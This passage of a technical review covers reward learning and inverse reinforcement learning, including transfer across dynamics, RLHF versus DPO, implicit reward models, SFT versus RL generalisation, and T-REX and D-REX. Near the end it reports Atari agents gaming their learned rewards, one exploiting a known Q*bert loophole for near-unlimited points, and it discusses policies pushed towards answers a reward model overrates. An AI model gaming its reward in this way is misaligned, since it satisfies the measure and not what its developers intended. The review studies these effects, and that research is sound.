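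Later work kept the same basic design. *OPIRL* (2021) used a learned reward to retrain agents on an ant with amputated legs and compared them with policies carried over unchanged. It attributed the failure of those policies to overfitting to the original environment. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tried to remove the restriction that the reward depend only on the state. Their method compresses states and actions into a form that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible, then learns the reward from that. They tested it on four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics.

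### Demonstrations from two environments

Watching demonstrators with the same goal in different environments also narrows down the reward. In the blocked corridor, a demonstrator climbs the ladder. This rules out the reward of 9 for pressing right in A, because someone with that reward would have pushed against the block.

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021) and Paul Rolland and colleagues (2022) worked out when two environments are enough. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain, each environment leaves its own set of shaping terms undetermined, with one degree of freedom for each state. Two environments leave only the terms that belong to both sets. If the only such terms add the same constant to every reward, the demonstrations determine the reward completely for practical purposes, since a constant makes no difference in a task that never ends. The condition for this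 is

rank of [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2 × (number of states) − 1

P₀ and P₁ contain the probabilities of moving between states in the two environments, and E assigns each state's value to all of its actions. With 20 states, the rank has to be 39.

This result assumes that the learner knows exactly how often each demonstrator takes each action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that even a tiny error in these frequencies can make the rank condition useless. Their example has two states, with a true reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In one environment, the agent lands in the first state 75% of the time whatever it does. In another, the chance is 25%, except that one action in the first state raises it slightly. The demonstrators have almost no control over which state they reach, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about which one they prefer. A reward with its sign reversed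 fits both demonstrators nearly perfectly, although the rank condition holds. In a third environment, where actions do control the state, an agent with the reversed reward loses about 4.8 in true return, which can be at most 10.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ that measures how different the two sets of undetermined shaping terms are. If both demonstrators are within e of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any environment is at most

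e / [c × sin²(θ/2)]

where c depends on the task and on how randomly the demonstrators act. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a grid with wind, where one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of equal strength. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better both to a south wind and to a grid with no wind and rearranged controls.

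The guarantee is far too weak to use directly. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor in the bound is 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the bound's constants tend to be large, but their experiments worked much better than the bound guarantees.

### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

The most informative comparison of rewards and policies comes from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Victor Villin and colleagues. Their learner first goes through all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each later demonstration, it picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect the best policy.

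Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. An environment outside the set can have an extra loss, which comes from any part of the reward that matters there but that none of the available environments can reveal. More demonstrations in the same environments cannot reduce this extra loss.

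One experiment used 100 mazes on a 7 by 7 grid, with the same three goals but different walls. A learner that chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The learner that chose often picked mazes in which the goals were out of reach. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another.

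The other main experiment used small random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, and the researchers then measured its worst loss across 1,000 new environments. They used two kinds of training set, each containing ten environments. In "uniformly diverse" sets, all pairs of environments were meant to be about equally different, while in "arbitrarily diverse" sets some pairs differed much more than others. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

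| Method | Learns | Demonstrations from | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Policy | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | Policy | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| GAIL | Reward, from its network | One environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Reward | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| The same, environments in turn | Reward | Ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
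| Earlier method for choosing environments | Reward | Chosen from ten | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| New method, both phases | Reward | Chosen from ten | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| New method, no first phase | Reward | Chosen from ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, the learned reward did worse than behavioural cloning on both kinds of training set. This contradicts the usual argument that a learned reward transfers better than a policy, but it fits the theory that one environment doesn't fully determine the reward. The reward learner had to guess the rest, and planning with those guesses worked less well than copying the demonstrations.

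On the uniformly diverse sets, most of the improvement came from varied demonstrations. A policy learned in one environment (behavioural cloning) had a loss of 15.05, while a policy learned in several (RIME) had a loss of 4.91. Learning a reward from varied demonstrations reduced the loss to 3.15, and choosing the environments reduced it to 2.86. These three steps account for about 83%, 14% and 2% of the total improvement. The split is approximate because RIME differs from behavioural cloning in more than its data.

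On the arbitrarily diverse sets, by contrast, a policy learned from several environments did worse than one cloned from a single environment, with a loss of 24.47 against 20.01. A reward learned from all ten environments in turn barely beat single-environment cloning, at 19.59. The loss fell substantially, to 12.63 (37% below cloning), only when the learner could choose the environments as well as separate the goal from the dynamics.

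Villin and colleagues aimed for an average angle of about 0.79 radians between environments in the uniformly diverse sets, using the same measure as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. The actual average was 0.03, compared with 0.57 in the arbitrarily diverse sets. Despite their label, pairs of "uniformly diverse" environments hardly differed on average by this measure, yet rewards learned from them transferred much better. The angle between two environments is evidently a poor guide to how much can be learned from ten environments together.

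The comparison also favours the reward learners at test time, because they receive the exact dynamics of each new environment and compute the best policy for it, whereas cloning and RIME use one fixed policy everywhere. A policy that took a description of the dynamics as an input could also adapt, but the experiment did not include one. Part of the gap between 4.91 and 3.15 may therefore be due to planning, which requires both a reward and known dynamics.

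The losses are also small in absolute terms. A figure of 15.05 means a loss of 0.15 over a run of 100 steps. With rewards of this size, even an agent that acts at random collects several units over such a run. The demonstrators were simulated, with exactly the kind of randomness the learner assumed. Villin and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the goal, the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would, but no amount of data removes the mistake.

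Choosing environments is practical when they are easy to change and demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory can alter the weight or friction of an object much more easily than it can hire another skilled operator. If the demonstrator is available only once, the learner has to choose all the environments in advance. The best method for choosing in advance did almost as well on the arbitrarily diverse sets, with a loss of 12.64, but in the mazes it worked less well than taking the environments in turn.

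## Is a reward easier to learn than a policy in language models?

When a language model writes a single answer, the dynamics never change, because the model always adds each new token to the end of the text. Learning a reward therefore can't help by generalising better to new dynamics. If learning a reward first does help, the most likely reason is that the reward is easier to learn than the policy from the same data.

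Developers can fit a language model to people's comparisons in one stage, as DPO does, or in two, by training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning. The two-stage method usually produces better models. This is puzzling because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the answers the language model writes during reinforcement learning add no new human judgements (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*).

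### Two routes to the same policy

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. A one-stage method with no penalty for moving away from the starting model treats the logarithm of an answer's probability as its reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this method fits the data best when A is four times as likely as B, since sigmoid(log 4) = 0.8. A two-stage method first trains a reward model, which scores A log 4, or about 1.39, higher than B. Reinforcement learning with a suitable bonus for varied answers then makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(reward), so A is again four times as likely as B.

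Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds in general, however few comparisons there are, provided that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of reward functions and both routes optimise perfectly. A similar result holds with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, if the network can represent the ideal policy.

The first condition is close to normal practice. Developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy, replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a score.

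### A controlled comparison on summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on short summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of small language models. They compared a one-stage route with a two-stage route. Both started from the same fine-tuned model and the same human comparisons, and both used DPO to train the policy. The one-stage route trained the policy directly on the human comparisons. The two-stage route first used them to train a reward model, which was the same network with one extra layer. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst.

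In theory, the two methods should perform equally well, but the two-stage method did clearly better when GPT-4o judged the summaries. When the second stage started from the fine-tuned model, the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. A second stage also improved a model that had already gone through DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same comparisons as DPO. GPT-4o's judgments might have been biased towards some quirk of these summaries, so the researchers also calculated the training objective itself, and the second stage improved that too.

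They then considered five explanations that they or others had proposed:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it, or what it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers are informative in themselves | The reward model labels them, so they contain no new human judgements |
| One-stage training fails to keep the model near its starting point | Both routes used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
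| Extra examples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the examples in the second stage barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | A second stage still improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from one model's answers |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which needs explaining too |

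Swamy and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out all of these as contributing causes. They accept that the explanation about varied data is right for some tasks, such as a maze. There, a learner can get the reward from comparisons showing that people prefer runs that reach the goal without crossing a wall to any other run, but to learn the policy from comparisons it needs examples that establish the best direction in every cell.

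### Searching among policies for simple rewards

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation depends on the generation-verification gap, the idea that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues had already assumed this. Swamy and colleagues add that even a large neural network tends to need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one. If the reward is simpler than the policy, the first stage can therefore learn a good reward from limited data. Reinforcement learning then computes a policy for that reward, so the two stages together search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

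In the 10 by 10 grid, this would narrow the search from about 4 × 10⁵⁹ policy tables to 100, one for each possible goal cell. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under conditions like those of the earlier theorem, a one-stage method would find the same policy as the two-stage method if it searched only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. But the only practical way they know to restrict the search like this is to learn the reward first.

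One objection to this explanation is that DPO's policy also determines a reward, so learning a policy might seem no harder than learning a reward. Swamy and colleagues answer that the numbers a language model uses to choose its next token are closer to a value function than to a reward, because they must reflect everything that could follow.

Suppose an answer has two words. If the first word is "cats", the two possible endings give total rewards of 2 and 0. If it is "dogs", both endings give 1. The ideal policy weights each finished answer by exp(reward), so the answers starting with "cats" have a total weight of e² + e⁰, or 8.4, and those starting with "dogs" have a total weight of 2e, or 5.4. The policy should therefore start with "cats" 61% of the time.

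A reward model only has to score finished answers, whereas a policy has to account for the combined weight of every possible ending when it chooses the first word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a summary of 50 tokens, there are more than 10²³⁰ endings after the first token. In the two-stage method, reinforcement learning approximates the result of this calculation, while DPO has to learn it from the comparisons. Converting between action values and a policy takes only an exponential or a logarithm, but getting either from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

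Three experiments support this account:

- **Smaller reward models.** Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as models of the same size did, and much larger ones did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries doesn't take a large network.
- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to plan, writing a summary should be about as easy as judging one. The second stage raised the win rate by about one point at most.
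- **A reward that is hard to learn.** ROUGE-L scores a summary by how many of its words appear, in order, in a summary written by a person. To score well on it without seeing that summary, a reward model would have to memorise the human summary of every post, and a policy that had memorised them could simply copy them out. The second stage gave no improvement, although another pass of ordinary DPO gave a slight one, so the model had not reached its limit.

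The last two results are impressive because the hypothesis predicted when the advantage would disappear. But they come from one task with small models, and nobody measured the complexity of the reward or the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap should close with enough comparisons. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points does not test this because, they suggest, learning the policy fully would need far more data than exists for this task.

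### Is a policy a worse judge than a reward model?

Any language model trained with DPO can also score answers. Its *implicit* reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before. An *explicit* reward model has a separate layer that maps the network's internal representation of the answer to a score. Researchers can train both from the same network on the same comparisons, then test how often each ranks new pairs of answers correctly.

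Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three sets of comparisons and tested on that set and five others. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on familiar data, practically a tie, and in more than 90% of those on the other datasets. The implicit reward was only modestly less accurate, by 3% on average and 7% at most.

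The difference affected further training. After DPO, one model had a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two more rounds of training raised this to 13.9% when the explicit reward ranked the model's new answers, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward ranked them.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to generate them, so the generation-verification gap does not explain why it would be harder to learn. The implicit reward depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability, not on how large that probability is. Suppose β is 0.5 and correct answers have to score 1 point more than incorrect ones. Training then needs to multiply the probability of correct answers by at most e², or about 7.4. If the starting model had a one in a trillion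 chance of writing a correct answer, the trained model could recognise every correct answer and still write one less than eight times in a trillion.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, round trips that visit every point in a network exactly once, which Leike and colleagues had used to show that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. On new networks, the implicit reward model produced no correct routes, but it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%.

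Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their sensitivity to exact wording. In one experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked these wordings perfectly. On paraphrases of these answers, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Token probabilities must add up to 1, so training that makes "Yes" more likely as a first word takes probability away from other openings, including "Sure". The explicit model works from the network's internal representation, which is similar for answers with similar meanings.

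They then tested six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
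| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did much better with new wording, but after training on chat, the implicit models were ten points better at judging maths and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain the implicit models' advantage. It rules out a general claim that explicit rewards generalise better, but it doesn't contradict Lin, Seto and colleagues, whose unfamiliar data were mostly other kinds of chat, web answers and summaries. After training on maths, neither kind of model did much better than chance on chat and code.

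Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may help explain why two-stage training produces models that write better. But they deny that it explains why explicit reward models judge text better, a result that Swamy and colleagues had counted as evidence for their hypothesis. Sensitivity to wording might also account for the two cases where the second stage gave no advantage. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L rewards exact wording, so a method that relies on exact wording would be at less of a disadvantage in both. The summarisation experiments don't show which explanation is right.

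### The dispute over fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A related dispute is whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked answers generalises better or worse than reinforcement learning (RL) with a program that checks the answers. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) summarised the usual view in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use directions such as "left".

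Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some fine-tuning, and used the same amount of computation. The figures are success rates for the card game and per-step accuracy for navigation, all under the new rules.

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown in pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
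| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse every time, while reinforcement learning improved it, but only by about three points in the card game. Part of that gain depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. With ten attempts, performance under the new card rule rose by 6.0 points, but with one attempt it rose by only 0.5. Without the initial fine-tuning, reinforcement learning failed completely on the card game because the model's answers were too disorganised for the checker to score.

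The experiment used a checker with the rules built in, not a learned reward, so it provides no evidence that a reward learned from people generalises better than a policy.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A fine-tuned model solved 98% of the familiar puzzles but none when the instructions renamed the four moves. When the researchers told the model to use the new names but accepted only the old ones, it solved 93%. It could still do the puzzles, but it kept using the old names, the only ones it had seen in training. Giving the moves random names in every training example raised the success rate with unfamiliar names from 0% to between 84% and 92%.

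On Chu and colleagues' card rule, varied instructions improved the same model only from 6% to 7%. That rule also uses numbers above 10, which never appeared in the training examples. When the examples included both varied instructions and step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning reached 89%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning.

The setup of this comparison favoured fine-tuning, because the reasoning examples came from a model that had already learned the same task by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak in Sokoban, where one of the two models solved only 43% of the familiar puzzles. It was rewarded there for matching an expert's move, so it too was partly learning to copy.

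Short training can also make fine-tuning look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved little at science and code and got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44% to 63% on a hard science test, from 38% to 55% on code and from 64% to 69% on following instructions. Smaller models gained little or got worse, and training on poor-quality solutions harmed even the large one. Longer training also made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

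*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, does accept that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, and proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data.

The newest reply, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares the amount of data each method uses. During reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several answers to each problem, while fine-tuning often uses just one. Hou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths, with eight answers per problem in reinforcement learning, and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did worse. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement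 learning had produced, came close. Fine-tuning on 138,000 correct and incorrect answers, matching the total from reinforcement learning, did as well or better.

Some of the original difference may come from the format of the answers. On one multiple-choice test, where guessing would score about 10%, the model scored 1.1% after fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions. A score this far below chance probably means the scoring program often failed to find an answer, rather than that the model had lost the ability to choose one.

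In the full-sized comparison, the best mixture took 90% of its answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. Fine-tuning can therefore pass on what a model learns through reinforcement learning, but in this experiment the reinforcement learning had to come first.

### Learning from one's own attempts

Answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning probably make such good teaching material partly because they resemble what the learner would already write. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied the related problem of how much a model forgets when it learns something new. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than fine-tuning. With either method, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot.

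They illustrated the cause with a small network that had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever correct label the network already tends to give. Fine-tuning trains it towards the chosen labels, even if other correct labels would require less change. When they chose correct labels that kept the network as close as possible to its original behaviour, fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning. In another test, fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

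Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually made little difference to forgetting. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because the model learned from its own current answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced that forgetting.

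These results show that the benefits of reinforcement learning can come from the answers a model trains on, without any advantage in how the reward generalises. They don't settle the dispute over generalisation, because they concern whether a model retains old abilities, not whether it applies a new one more widely.

The same distinction matters for the summarisation experiments. When all the comparisons came from the starting model's own summaries, a second stage that began from the same model only matched DPO. The reward model was relabelling the kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. The second stage helped when it began from the DPO model, because the reward model could score that model's new, unlabelled summaries without more comparisons.

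Practice also needs a judge that can recognise a good answer that differs from the example. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tried reinforcement learning with no separate judge. They rewarded a model's reasoning by the log-probability the model then gave to a reference answer. In maths, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, or better. On long answers that no program could check, it only matched fine-tuning on the reference answers. The model's reasoning shrank almost to nothing, after which the training was nearly the same as that fine-tuning.

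### Does judging generalise further than doing?

A common worry about advanced AI is that its abilities will extend to new situations further than its good aims will. One reply is that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so a system's understanding of what people want should keep up with its abilities. For example, checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and children know what they want long before they can get it. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model has plenty to learn from. An unsure judge can also give a low score and do little harm, while an unsure agent still has to choose an action.

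A reward model is often a small layer on top of a language model, but that layer relies on everything the large network has learned, so its size is little evidence of how hard judging is. Swamy and colleagues' small but complete reward models are better evidence that a reward is easier to learn, though only for summaries. Razin and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because explicit reward models trained on chat ranked only 62% of maths and code answers correctly, when guessing would get 50%.

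The best objection is that scoring ordinary answers more accurately is not enough, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. Giving unfamiliar answers low scores helps only if the reward model can identify them as unfamiliar.

A reward model that judges well must also influence what the policy does. After training, the policy usually acts without the reward model, and in a new situation it may do something the reward model would have scored badly. A developer can keep using the reward model by having the policy write several answers and choosing the one with the highest score. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, explicit reward models chose better answers this way than implicit ones did, but they could only choose among answers the policy had written.

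## What lets an agent outperform the people it learned from?

A policy trained to copy people can outperform them by cancelling out their random errors or combining what different people know. Supporters of reward learning hope an agent that knows the goal might go further and find a better way to reach it than anyone has shown it. This works only if the learned reward captures what the demonstrators wanted and leaves out what they did badly.

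### Why inferring a reward is not enough

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal or nearly optimal. A demonstrator who mistakes an open cell for a wall and always walks around it might take 17 moves to reach the goal instead of 15. A reward that penalises the cell fits this route better than the true reward does, so an agent that plans perfectly for the learned reward also takes 17 moves.

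Maximum-entropy methods can allow for occasional errors. If the demonstrator made the detour on one trip in twenty, such a method could treat it as a random error, but it could not tell a detour made on every trip from a preference.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copies mistakes for a related reason. Syed and Schapire (2008) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that an agent that matches the demonstrator's feature totals will perform about as well as the demonstrator, even if the demonstrator performs badly.

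To outperform a demonstrator, the learner needs to distinguish the demonstrator's aims from their mistakes. The information to do this can come from prior knowledge of the task, a ranking of the demonstrations, people's judgements of the agent's own behaviour, or a model of how people make mistakes.

### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire's driving simulator had three features: speed, avoiding other cars and staying on the road. They specified by hand that more of each was better, but did not tell the learner how much each one mattered. The true reward is then a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

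The learner looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the demonstrator:

v = max over policies of the min over weights w of [w · μ(policy) − w · μ(demonstrator)]

As before, μ lists each feature's discounted total. If a policy's totals are all at least 2 higher than the demonstrator's, its return is at least 2 higher whatever the weights. If its totals are higher for two features and equal for the third, the guaranteed advantage is 0, because the true reward might depend only on the third. The best guaranteed advantage is never negative, since some mixture of policies matches the demonstrator's totals exactly.

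The algorithm finds this policy by treating the problem as a game. It starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst compared with the demonstrator, and repeats. An even mixture of all the policies it computed comes close to the best guarantee.

Syed and Schapire compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's using demonstrations from two drivers. One drove fast and didn't care about collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

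| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Agent that matches the totals | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Agent that knows the signs | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Agent that matches the totals | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Agent that knows the signs | Medium | 0 | 0 |
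| None | Agent that knows the signs | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The agent that knew the signs drove the same way after watching the bad driver as it did with no demonstrator at all, so its improvement apparently came entirely from what the researchers had told it. The fast driver did influence the agent, which had to drive fast too to guarantee that it would match that driver's return, and it accepted some collisions as a result.

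The method would fail if the bad driver wanted to hit cars, as one of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrators did. A designer who doesn't know whether each feature raises or lowers the reward can give the learner each feature together with its negative. But then a gain on one is an equal loss on the other, so the guaranteed advantage is always 0 and the learner goes back to matching the demonstrator. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) also uses partial knowledge of the reward to find policies that consistently beat the expert, given a diagram of the environment's causes and effects.

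### Ranking the demonstrations

It may be easier to rank imperfect demonstrations than to list which features are good. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from such a ranking. T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, instead of one that makes them all look good. In the grid, if some demonstrators walk through the open cell and their shorter trips rank higher, a penalty on that cell no longer fits.

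T-REX applies the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of demonstrations, with the penalty

−log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

where r is a demonstration's total learned reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any set of unranked demonstrations, but here it gives every pair a penalty of 0.69, so training moves away from it.

The learned reward can also apply to performances better than any in the data. Suppose three players of *Breakout*, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, clear 5, 15 and 30 bricks. A reward for each missing brick fits their ranking and gives a higher score to a screen with 100 bricks missing. But a reward that stops rising at 30 bricks fits the ranking equally well, so whether the learned reward keeps rising depends on the network's inductive bias.

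The demonstrators in the main Atari experiments were programs at an early stage of reinforcement learning. For each game, Brown and colleagues saved 12 versions of a program, recorded one full game from each, and ranked the recordings by their true scores. The reward network received the screen images, with the score and remaining lives hidden, but not the players' actions. Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, so for most games the researchers trained the network on 6,000 pairs of short excerpts. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

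Crowdworkers also compared the same recordings, as a test of human rankings. The table gives the true game scores. The T-REX figures come from the best of three training runs, and the cloned policy learned from the same recordings.

| Game | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowdworkers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 | 253 |
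| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games with true rankings and in five with the crowdworkers' rankings. The crowdworkers ranked between 59% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and were least accurate on *Enduro*, where the agent scored almost nothing.

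An agent can beat these demonstrators and still be far from superhuman. The agent scored −2 in *Pong*, which means it still lost on average. In *Seaquest* it scored 747, less than 1% of the 101,120 in the best demonstration used by Borja Ibarz and colleagues in 2018. Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on recordings of human novices, ranked by score. It beat the best novice in three of five games, including *Q\*bert*, where it scored 6,869 against 875. But it scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the best novice scored 2,600, and lost in *Ms Pacman* by 551 to 1,360. Both games, like *Hero*, involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims.

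An agent can score highly even when its learned reward is inaccurate. In *Q\*bert*, the learned reward was a poor guide to the true score, but the agent found a repeatable way to earn points by making an enemy jump off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

Results on simulated robots varied in the same way. A two-legged "cheetah" trained with T-REX on the weakest demonstrations covered a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best of those demonstrations and 199.1 for an agent trained on the true reward. A four-legged "ant" trained with T-REX covered only 7.3, although its best demonstration covered 54.6.

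Ranking the cheetah's demonstrations by when the learning program produced them worked about as well as ranking them by quality, and gave a distance of 51.4. An agent may therefore not need quality rankings if it can watch someone improve with practice.

### When the demonstrator is beatable

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove a condition that guarantees an improvement. The agent outperforms the demonstrator if

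demonstrator's regret > 2e / (1 − γ) + d

Here e is the learned reward's largest error in any state, and d is the largest difference between the agent's feature totals and those of the best policy. The term 2e/(1 − γ) equals the earlier bound on the regret of an agent that optimises a slightly wrong reward.

With e = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and d = 0, the demonstrator's regret must exceed 2. If the best possible return is 90, the guarantee covers a demonstrator who earns 60 but not one who earns 89. This helps explain why half-trained programs are easy to beat. Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations that were on average 38 times better than T-REX's. They combined these with thousands of comparisons and beat the best demonstration in only three of nine games.

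Rankings help reduce e because each comparison rules out some rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. Brown, Goo and Niekum calculate that random cuts would halve the remaining space each time, so seven would remove more than 99% of it. Real comparisons are not random cuts, and several may rule out the same rewards.

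D-REX produces a ranking without asking people for one. It clones the demonstrator's policy, then makes versions that act randomly on a share of steps, such as 25%, 50% or 75%. It ranks versions with more random actions lower, on the assumption that they perform worse, and passes the ranking to T-REX. The resulting agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. One exploited a known loophole in *Q\*bert* that allows almost unlimited points.

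Random actions cannot reveal a consistent mistake, though. In the grid, the cloned policy always walks around the open cell, while its noisy versions sometimes enter it. D-REX ranks the noisy runs lower, so it would tend to learn that the cell is bad, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does.

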